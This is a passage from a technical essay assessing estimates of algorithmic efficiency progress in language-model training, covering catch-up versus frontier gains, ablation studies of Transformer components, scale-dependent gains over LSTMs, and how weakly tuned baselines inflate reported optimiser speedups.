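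Ho and colleagues drew similar lines and got ten estimates of progress, ranging from 2 to 400 times a year. The two highest, 300 and 400, come from overlapping ranges of capability and so partly from the same models. They consider these results less reliable than their main estimate and use them only as a check.

Scher replies that the exact number is uncertain but that nearly all the lines are steeper than threefold a year. Ten of the 12 fall more than eightfold a year. This is a fair defence against random noise, which should make slopes too shallow about as often as too steep. A small sample widens the interval without moving its centre, and using a median reduces the effect of extreme lines.

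The result may also have depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Meta and xAI trained them with unusually large amounts of compute, so almost any later model of similar capability looks efficient beside them. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Dependence on these two models is therefore a problem for the 60-fold figure but only a minor one for the 16-fold figure.

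### Biases that more data would not remove

Other objections concern errors that mostly inflate the estimated rate. The method keeps the model with the least compute at each level, and some models qualify only because their recorded compute is too low. As more models come out, such an error is more likely to fall at the end of a line and make it too steep. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of 200-fold a year because of a few mistaken entries in the compute database. Scher then corrected those entries, but smaller errors are harder to find.

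The start of a line can also be too high. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach level 45, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, and a week is too short for training methods to have improved tenfold. GPT-4 is the first model at levels 5, 10, 15 and 20 because weaker predecessors lack either scores or compute estimates. GPT-4 scores 21.5, so it used far more compute than level 5 required. Both problems exaggerate the later fall in compute. However, the data may also lack efficient recent models whose developers keep their compute secret, which would make the fall look smaller.

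The benchmark scores also include the benefits of post-training, while most of the recorded compute figures cover pretraining alone, so a shift towards post-training looks like a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Scher thinks the omission is small because post-training probably added less than 10% to the compute of most models in the data. The omission is larger for models with heavy post-training, such as Grok 4. If a model used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, its true total would be twice the recorded one, and an apparent 16-fold fall over one year in the compute needed for a given score would really be eightfold.

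The same reasoning applies to longer thinking. Scher's data use each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, so recent models look efficient to train partly because they use more compute when they run. Scher considers this running compute small for the dangerous tasks that matter most to policy. It matters more for a takeoff model, because the same chips have to run large numbers of automated researchers.

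### Catching up and moving the frontier

The largest question about the 16- to 60-fold result is whether it measures the kind of progress that takeoff models need. Scher calls it catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after some model has already reached it. Frontier progress is how much better methods raise the best capability available from a given compute budget. Takeoff models need the frontier rate because they are used to estimate how far AI systems could advance beyond the best existing ones on fixed hardware.

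Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know which methods worked, and can train on the outputs of the model it is chasing. Scher deliberately kept distilled models in the data because followers do have this help, but including them would bias a frontier estimate upwards. However, if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, old methods would need enormous budgets to match the newest models, and the frontier gain would be large, though nobody has tested this by scaling old methods that far.

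In April 2026, Meta said that its new model, Muse Spark, could match Llama 4 Maverick, which it had released a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta had completely rebuilt its training methods over nine months. A company rebuilding its methods can adopt techniques that its rivals already use, so its gain may be much larger than the industry's.

For some purposes, catch-up is the right quantity. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, uses a range of 3 to 60 times a year to estimate how long limits on training compute would stay effective. The compute needed for a dangerous model would fall a thousandfold in 6.3 years at the low end of that range and 1.7 years at the high end. After a drop that large, much smaller, unmonitored computer clusters might be enough.

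### What newer capability data imply

Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work, contains no estimate of the yearly rate newer than Ho's essay. The Epoch Capabilities Index has continued to grow, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces a Bayesian version from November 2026 with better-justified uncertainty. Converting the index into an efficiency rate still requires a figure for how much compute one point corresponds to.

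Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 6.5 points per log point of compute, from Epoch AI's research. At that rate, the recent pace of 15 points a year equals 2.3 log points of effective compute. If physical compute grew fivefold a year, it supplied 1.6 of these, and the remaining 0.7 is a twofold gain in efficiency. The Rosetta Stone paper's numbers imply a much larger gain. The leading models it covers improved by 0.69 capability units a year after April 2024, and dividing by its k of 0.168 gives 4.1 log points. Subtracting the same 1.6 leaves 2.5, a twelvefold gain in efficiency.

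The 6.5 figure is probably too high, because it implies that efficiency was falling in the slower period before April 2024. It converts that period's 8 points a year into 1.2 log points, and fivefold growth in physical compute would have supplied more than that by itself. Physical compute may also have grown more slowly at the frontier than the fivefold trend. Ho observes in an essay for Epoch AI that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If compute had not grown at all, even the 6.5 figure would imply a tenfold gain in efficiency.

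Based on these calculations, the recent rate was probably above threefold a year on the benchmarks in the index, but the speed-up may apply to fewer kinds of task than the index suggests. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four capability measures, and those three lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

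Takeoff modellers have not agreed on the higher rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, combines four estimates into a gain of 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It prioritises the efficiency of running models, which partly explains the lower figure, but even the top of its range is below Ho's best guess for training.

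## The view that much of the measured gain comes from scaling up compute

The threefold and tenfold estimates both start from finished models and credit better methods with whatever improvement compute does not explain. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained small models, measured the gains from individual improvements, and checked whether together they matched the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies. At small scale, the combined gain was less than a hundredfold. To get closer to the larger figure, the team had to conclude that some improvements become more valuable as training compute grows. If so, part of the measured progress came from using older methods at larger scale.

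### Taking out one improvement at a time

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or revert one component of a training method to see what it contributes. For each test, the team swapped one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer for an alternative, tried several learning rates, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This was the lowest loss that every version could reach, and it means that a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200.

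Three changes stood out. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and doing it before each block's main computation instead of after improved efficiency 1.87-fold. Replacing an older optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) with AdamW gave a 1.67-fold gain, and rotary encoding, a newer way to represent each token's position in the text, gave a 1.44-fold gain. A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, gave a 1.17-fold gain. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%.

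The efficiency gains from individual changes do not multiply as most analyses assume. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the gains measured for each change separately gives an expected gain of 3.55 times, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one.

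They found a larger shortfall when they went back further, to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for text before the Transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once. Multiplying the separate gains from LSTM to modern Transformer gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

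Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts were not designed for it, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, a much smaller shortfall for the four Transformer components. Still, a forecaster who multiplies separately measured improvements will probably get too high a total.

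The team then included three improvements it had not tested, using estimates from other research. These were factors of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The total was 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which is 1/290 of 22,000.

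### A gap that widens with compute

To look for the missing gains, the team trained LSTMs, retro Transformers and modern Transformers on the same web text with the same tokeniser, in a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a modern Transformer at the low end of the tested range, and 29 times as much at the high end.

The fitted curves show why. Here L is the loss, C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that the team assumes no model can remove:

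Modern Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

With ten times the compute, the Transformer cuts its removable loss by 19% and the LSTM by 14%. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that an LSTM needs to match a Transformer:

C_LSTM = constant × C_Transformer^(0.093/0.067) = constant × C_Transformer^1.39

Dividing both sides by the Transformer's compute leaves a gain that grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4, so no single number describes the gain at every scale.

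The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and replacing AdamW with the older optimiser also made little difference to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the later refinements give roughly the same gain at every scale. But if the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real and persists, it would roughly double the modern design's advantage over the retro one between 10¹⁵ FLOP and the budgets of 2023. The distinction between one scale-dependent invention and many scale-independent ones is therefore less sharp than their summary implies.

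### The correction to Kaplan's scaling rule

The second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for this split that strongly favoured larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 in their study of the Chinchilla model. For each tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule multiplies model size by 5.4 and training text by 1.9, while the Chinchilla rule multiplies them by 2.8 and 3.5.

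Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of Kaplan's earlier mistake without training models to measure it. They took the Chinchilla scaling law as correct, calculated the loss that Kaplan's split would produce at each compute budget, and then worked out how much compute the better split would need for the same loss. By their formula, switching makes almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

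*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error lasted two years because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The calculation assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule closely. Developers who already trained smaller models on more text gained less from the correction.

### Rebuilding the gain up to 2023

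For 2023, the reconstruction uses a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and multiplies three factors:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The two scale-dependent changes are the switch from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule and the correction to that rule. The factor of 2.6 covers improvements that the team treats as equally valuable at every scale. Mixture of experts, at about twofold, would account for most of it, and the remaining factor of 1.3 matches the measured advantage of the modern Transformer over the retro one. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

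The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the gap. But the reconstruction starts in 2012 and the 22,000-fold figure in 2014, so the yearly rates are easier to compare. The reconstruction gives a 2.1-fold gain a year (0.74 log points), against a measured 2.8-fold (1.04 log points), so it accounts for about 70% of the measured rate in log terms.

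An abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also by Gundlach and colleagues, gave a total gain of 6,930 instead of 3,360 for the same period. The totals differ by a factor of two, but the yearly rates are close, at 2.2 and 2.1 respectively, and the scale-dependent share is close to 90% in both.

### One set of models, two growth rates

If a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm, the fixed older method against which gains are measured. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that have the same design but use increasing amounts of training compute. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because the gap widens with compute. Their advantage over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at about twofold, so the growth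 rate is zero.

Both calculations describe the models correctly, but a developer who already uses dense Transformers would get only a one-time twofold gain from the new design, however fast the advantage over LSTMs kept growing. A forecast of future progress should be based on the gain over current methods, and a long historical trend may mostly measure the gain over a method that developers have abandoned.

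This could have inflated the threefold estimate, because Ho and colleagues' main equation assumes the same efficiency gain at every scale. If Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, large recent models will perform better than the equation predicts from their size, and the extra performance can only show up in the equation as an effect of their later dates.

A comment under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes this view. After 2018 the dataset contains many models of different sizes from around the same time, so if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fitted equation should have shown no progress. This defence is reasonable in principle, but compute and date rise together in the data, as the comment concedes, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho has since accepted, in an essay for Epoch AI, that statistical estimates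 of this kind mostly assume that algorithmic gains do not depend on scale.

The estimated efficiency gain is much smaller when compute is held fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) makes this comparison using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the path that frontier compute actually took, but would have risen 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025, which gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months.

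That period is too short, because the comparison starts from an LSTM of the kind available in 2012. Gundlach's 2026 follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 instead, which works out to 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling time of 18 months. Even this slower average is misleading about the recent past, because most of the gain came from a single change, the move to Transformers.

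### How far the curves can be trusted

Experiments directly support the finding of small gains in small models, but the claim that two inventions explain most of the gain in large models depends on extending the fitted curves far beyond those experiments. The Transformer runs used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷, while the 2023 compute budget is 1.3 × 10²². Ho describes an earlier version of this analysis as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and notes that the relationship between gains and scale might change at larger scales.

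The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need nearly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a retro Transformer trained with the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run tested. The 2023 budget is a trend value for notable models, and the largest training runs used far more. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, used about 300 times as much. For such models, the same curves imply an even larger gain, with even less evidence to support it.

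Statistical error in the fit is a smaller worry than differences between studies. The 95% intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001, but exponents can differ much more from one study to another. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 for the Transformer, while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokeniser and different text. The LSTM's exponent also depends on how well the team tuned it.

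To test the effect of such errors, Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range is less informative because the altered curves no longer pass through the measured losses.

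The table converts the first range into yearly rates. It also includes a more pessimistic case, in which the Transformer's advantage stops growing at 29, the highest value measured, while the Chinchilla correction still contributes 3.7 and mixture of experts still contributes 2.

| Assumption | Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage stops growing at 29 | 215 times | 1.6 times |
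| Exponent difference 25% smaller | 485 times | 1.8 times |
| Main reconstruction | 3,360 times | 2.1 times |
| Exponent difference 25% larger | 35,860 times | 2.6 times |

A 74-fold difference in the total over eleven years changes the yearly rate only from 1.8 to 2.6. All four rates are below Ho and colleagues' 2.8. The reconstruction is therefore fairly robust evidence that known changes to architecture and model size explain less than the full measured rate, but weaker evidence that scale dependence explains nearly all of the rest. In the pessimistic case, about half of the measured rate, in log points, would be unexplained.

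Published results from 2017 provide a rough check within the extrapolated range. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the original Transformer matched or beat the best translation systems with 20 to 50 times less compute. The smaller of the two original Transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at that scale Gundlach and colleagues' fits imply a gain of about 90 times over an LSTM. The figures are of roughly the same order of magnitude, but translation is a different task, and at least one of the rival systems was a group of convolutional networks, not an LSTM.

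Mixture of experts may be a third invention whose gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant twofold gain because the comparisons they found suggested a gain of twofold or less. Forethought cites two later scaling studies that found larger gains, one of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute. The two studies disagree widely, since the higher figure applies to the smaller compute budget.

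In a comment under MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post that presents the research, a reader offers a reason why many comparisons find low gains from mixture-of-experts models. These models need a different amount of text per active parameter than dense models do, so a test that uses the same ratio for both puts them at a disadvantage. Using a gain of 7 instead of 2 for mixture-of-experts would raise the reconstructed total gain from 3,360 to nearly 12,000 and make it even more dependent on scale.

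### A second set of experiments

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, had already tested the idea in a simpler way. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at different scales, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at larger ones. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each, with and without various improvements. They measured compute in training steps, so a gain of 2 means the changed model reached the baseline's final loss in half as many steps.

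| Change to the baseline | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three as compute-independent. These helped in both models, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which does not fit the label well. The last two, multi-query and sparse attention, are classified as compute-dependent. They reduced efficiency in the smaller model and came close to the baseline in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues read this as the start of a rising trend, but two nearby sizes are too few to tell whether the gain would ever exceed 1.

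Some of the measurements are also odd. FlashAttention changes how a chip moves data during training but not the mathematics, so its gain should be exactly 1. The reported 1.06 gives an idea of the noise. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain above 1 by the stated method, but the reported gain is 0.96. Correcting that figure would strengthen the case that sparse attention improves with scale, but the discrepancy also raises doubts about the other figures. In both models, the combined gain from the three compute-independent changes was close to the product of their separate gains, unlike the gain from the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested together.

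Multi-query attention is a poor test of the theory for another reason. It reduces the memory a model needs when it runs, and its inventor never expected it to lower training loss. In the original tests on small models, it barely changed training time but made one part of text generation 12 times faster. That is a large benefit at small scale, but the Chicago experiments did not measure generation speed.

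*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) draws much of its case from published results and attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances. It estimates gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, against 1.7 times each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation. The compute-dependent share depends on the method of counting, and falls to 86 to 89% when measured in logarithms, which suit gains that multiply. This is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%, partly because both groups count the Transformer as compute-dependent and it dominates both totals.

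Josephson also concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, but the history of these inventions does not support this. Training the two original Transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, and they already outperformed competing models. Mixture of experts was useful in small models before anyone used it in large ones, and multi-query attention also first appeared in small models. An invention can become more valuable with scale and still show a clear benefit in a small experiment. The Chinchilla correction supports Josephson's conclusion better, because its benefit almost disappears at modest compute budgets.

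### Sorting progress into types

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts Gundlach and colleagues' account and uses it in a wider breakdown. The essay estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer, probably total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. This includes a factor of perhaps 3 from mixture of experts, less than 1.5 from the components tested in the ablations, and 2 from techniques the ablations left out. The other categories are methods for handling longer texts, engineering that gets more out of particular hardware, better data, and changes, such as reasoning training, that the essay does not count as efficiency.

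Hardware engineering is a separate category because it has a ceiling. A chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity, and a developer can't store a number in less than one bit. Such work might make a crude early program 20 times faster, but the gains cannot keep compounding for decades. The essay applies the breakdown to nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2, with guessed factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. These multiply to 600, but they were chosen to fit that total, so the match is not evidence for the breakdown.

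One reply under the essay argues that data from openly documented models contradict it. Developers used 30% of a chip's theoretical speed in a 2019 system and between 38 and 55% in several large runs in 2024. That would limit the engineering gain to about twofold, well short of 20. The revised essay partly accepts this point and treats much of the engineering as recovering the efficiency that larger clusters lose. Gundlach's follow-up also supports a small figure, a little over twofold between 2019 and 2024, although uncertainty about how OpenAI trained GPT-2 could reduce that to almost nothing.

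The same reply lists more than a dozen techniques in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's recent models that the ablations did not cover, and puts the gain from one of them, the Muon optimiser, at about twofold. A member of Gundlach's team answered that these techniques fall outside the study, which ends in mid-2023. That is a fair defence of the paper, but the essay's estimate runs to 2026 and so relies on a guess for the last three years. The estimate has already risen once, from a range of 3 to 5 up to 10, after comments on the first draft.

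The reply's most striking evidence comes from HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a short passage. DeepMind's Gopher models matched the scores of two other families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with roughly a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation or data written for the test, so the reply presents the difference as a large gain from better methods. But Gopher dates from 2021 and the other two from 2023, so the more efficient models came first, the opposite of what progress over time would produce. The essay's author responds by pointing to Gopher's training text, which included about 20 times as much material from books. The comparison shows that developers can differ tenfold in efficiency at around the same time, but it doesn't show how fast the best methods improve.

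### Progress at a fixed size

A public competition provides a more direct measure of progress without scaling. Since 2024, participants in the NanoGPT speedrun have tried to train a model of about 124 million active parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The rules fix the dataset and the hardware, and every record comes with its code and training curves. Gundlach combines these records with estimates for the original GPT-2 and finds that the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly thirtyfold in total.

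The result supports one part of the scale-dependence view. With model size and data held constant, progress measured in log points was less than half as fast as the threefold estimate. None of the winning techniques clearly depended on scale, and they helped slightly more in the smallest model than in versions with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Some may work only at one size, and the competition's founder expects some not to carry over to larger models.

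The speedrun also suggests that the ablations missed some of the gains. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments predict a gain of 2.85 times at this scale, while the speedrun's average pace implies 6.77 times. Gundlach thinks over-optimisation for the contest explains some of the difference, but that the experiments probably left out real innovations. The missing factor of 2.4 equals about 24% a year, on top of the 30% a year that the experiments imply for the same period.

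## Whether older methods were tuned as carefully as newer ones

The measured gap between an old method and a new one, such as the LSTM and the Transformer, depends on how well researchers tuned each. Training requires choosing many settings, called hyperparameters, in advance. The most important is usually the learning rate. Others include the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments, and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Researchers find good values mostly by trial and error, and a method's inventors have more reason to spend that effort on their invention than on the baseline they hope to beat. Part of the gain they report may therefore come from better tuning.

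### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

Suppose a standard optimiser needs 1.2 times as much compute as a new one when both are well tuned. The new optimiser's inventors tune it carefully but copy the baseline's settings from an older paper, and with those settings the baseline uses 1.67 times as much compute as it needs. They report a gain of 1.2 × 1.67, or about 2. If five papers on five different improvements do this with the same baseline, a forecaster who multiplies their results gets 2⁵ = 32, while the true gains multiply to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The remaining factor of about 13 comes from counting the baseline's poor tuning five times, although a developer can fix it only once.

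Waste on this scale is easy to overlook because loss changes slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute about 1/α times as large (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*). Some estimates of α for language models are as low as 0.05, so a 2% difference in loss can mean a 40% difference in compute.

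Extra trials can also make a method look better by luck. METR (2026) had AI agents try to speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun and tracked each agent's best result so far. Training times vary from run to run, so the best of many attempts is often a lucky one. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but when METR retested the final versions of their training code, they were no faster than the starting point. A research team that tries fifty settings for its own method and one for the baseline can get the same kind of false gain.

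Comparing setups before training ends can also mislead, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and the resulting drop in loss differs between setups. In experiments for OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, one setup appeared to have a twofold advantage in compute, but this vanished once the learning rate came down. Nobody had expected that advantage to be real, but in a less familiar case, researchers who stopped at the same point could easily have reported a twofold improvement.

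Weak baselines are common in neighbouring fields. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the standard methods perform. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that tune the software for running language models, one piece of chip code was 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable one.

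### Earlier retests

In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used the same kind of large automated search to tune the settings of several language-model designs. The standard LSTM, then two decades old, outperformed more recent designs that were thought to have replaced it.

In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues similarly tested many proposed modifications to the Transformer in one shared setup and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did help were either minor changes or came from the codebase the team used for the tests, which suggests that many published gains depend on details of the original software.

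*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour et al., 2023) retested methods claimed to speed up the training of BERT and T5, two early families of Transformers. When all methods got the same compute budget, their gains disappeared relative to a baseline whose learning rate had fully decayed by the end of training.

These retests mostly concern refinements to an established design. They give little reason to doubt that the Transformer was a large advance, but they do suggest discounting the many smaller improvements that followed it.

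### New optimisers against a well-tuned AdamW

Inventors of recent optimisers have typically claimed that theirs train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives and found that many of these claims came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several papers had used the training recipe from OpenAI's GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser with no real advantage could therefore have appeared to double training speed.

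Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser the same way. They started from settings close to those its inventors recommended, tried a range of values for one setting at a time, and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, this search would have taken too much compute, so they extrapolated good settings from smaller models. They checked this with a full search for AdamW at that size, and the extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

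No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together rather than each parameter separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW in models of up to 520 million parameters and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, where the speedup no longer improved scores on other benchmarks.

Using identical settings for every optimiser would also have been unfair. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

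A comparison can mislead even when the baseline has been tuned. Sophia's inventors, who claimed a twofold gain, had searched for AdamW's best learning rate. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best rate much lower. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia in models under 500 million parameters.

Poor settings can also hide a real gain. Qiu and colleagues worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a network gets wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimiser called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect rules, their advantage disappeared quickly as the models grew. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is why other teams found shrinking gains, since careful tuning is impractical for larger models.

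*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, partly supports them. It again found only a 10% advantage for standard Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. When the researchers held the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of using ordinary weight decay, the advantage rose to 20 to 30% and grew with longer training. The earlier decline was therefore at least partly due to how researchers controlled the weights, not to a fixed limit on Muon.

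Evidence from larger models is limited. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the same follow-up found that the modified Muon reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW, but the researchers had picked the settings for both by hand. *ARO* (2026) proposes rules for fair comparisons in models up to that size, but acknowledges that exhaustive tuning becomes too expensive when large models train for a long time.

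Small models allow a cleaner test. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned the main learning rate of both Muon and AdamW in models with 60 million parameters, and Muon's loss was still 0.03 to 0.20 lower than AdamW's. The paper didn't separately tune Muon's secondary learning rate, but better values would have changed Muon's loss by less than 0.02.

Careful studies can still disagree about which optimiser is best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that two refinements of AdamW beat Muon, while Wen, Hall and colleagues found the reverse. They attribute much of the difference to batch size. Their own experiments used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the most thoroughly tuned experiments in the other study used at most 100,000.

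The tuned comparisons support a gain of 1.1 to 1.4 times for the best new optimisers at around a billion parameters. If the original claim was a twofold gain, between half and six-sevenths of it, measured on a log scale, was not real at that size.

### Competitions with fixed rules for tuning

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, fixes how much tuning each method gets instead of leaving that decision to its inventors. Entrants can change the training algorithm but not the model, and they compete on identical hardware to reach a target score in the least time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries. Under one set of rules, each entry got five attempts at each task, with settings drawn from a range its entrants had specified in advance. The organisers repeated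 this five times and used the median.

The winner, a version of Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average than a tuned relative of AdamW. Under a second set of rules, which allowed no outside tuning, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8%. These averages are rough because the organisers treated a missed target as if it had been reached just after the deadline. The tasks also included image recognition, speech and medical scans, so the figures don't measure the rate of progress for language models. But they are much smaller than the twofold gains that inventors often report.

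The next round shows how much of an optimiser's success can come from its settings. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, compared 13 entries, each of which had to use one set of hyperparameters for nine tasks. Second place went to an entry based on AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term memory of past adjustments to AdamW. The entrants had set this memory to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted at most about 113,000, so it had no real effect and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the memory finished twelfth.

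Versions of Muon from two entrants scored 0.28 and 0.42 on a scale where 1 means the fastest on every task. The organisers swapped parts between the two versions one at a time and found that better settings explained almost four-fifths of the difference and faster code explained the rest.

They also tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimisers. On a measure of training speed, Muon scored 6% below the AdamW relative when one combination had to serve all nine tasks, but 31% above it when each task could have its own best combination. The gain from switching to Muon therefore depends on how much tuning the developer does, even when the tasks and hardware are fixed.

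### How well Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM

In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress up to 2023, most of the gain comes from the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, so badly chosen LSTM settings would inflate the estimated gain. They tried to treat the two designs alike. They trained each at 11 sizes with eight learning rates, estimated the best rate for each size, and fitted a rule linking that rate to model size. They took most of the LSTM's other settings from the 2017 study by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, and confirmed that one layer worked better than two at every size they tested.

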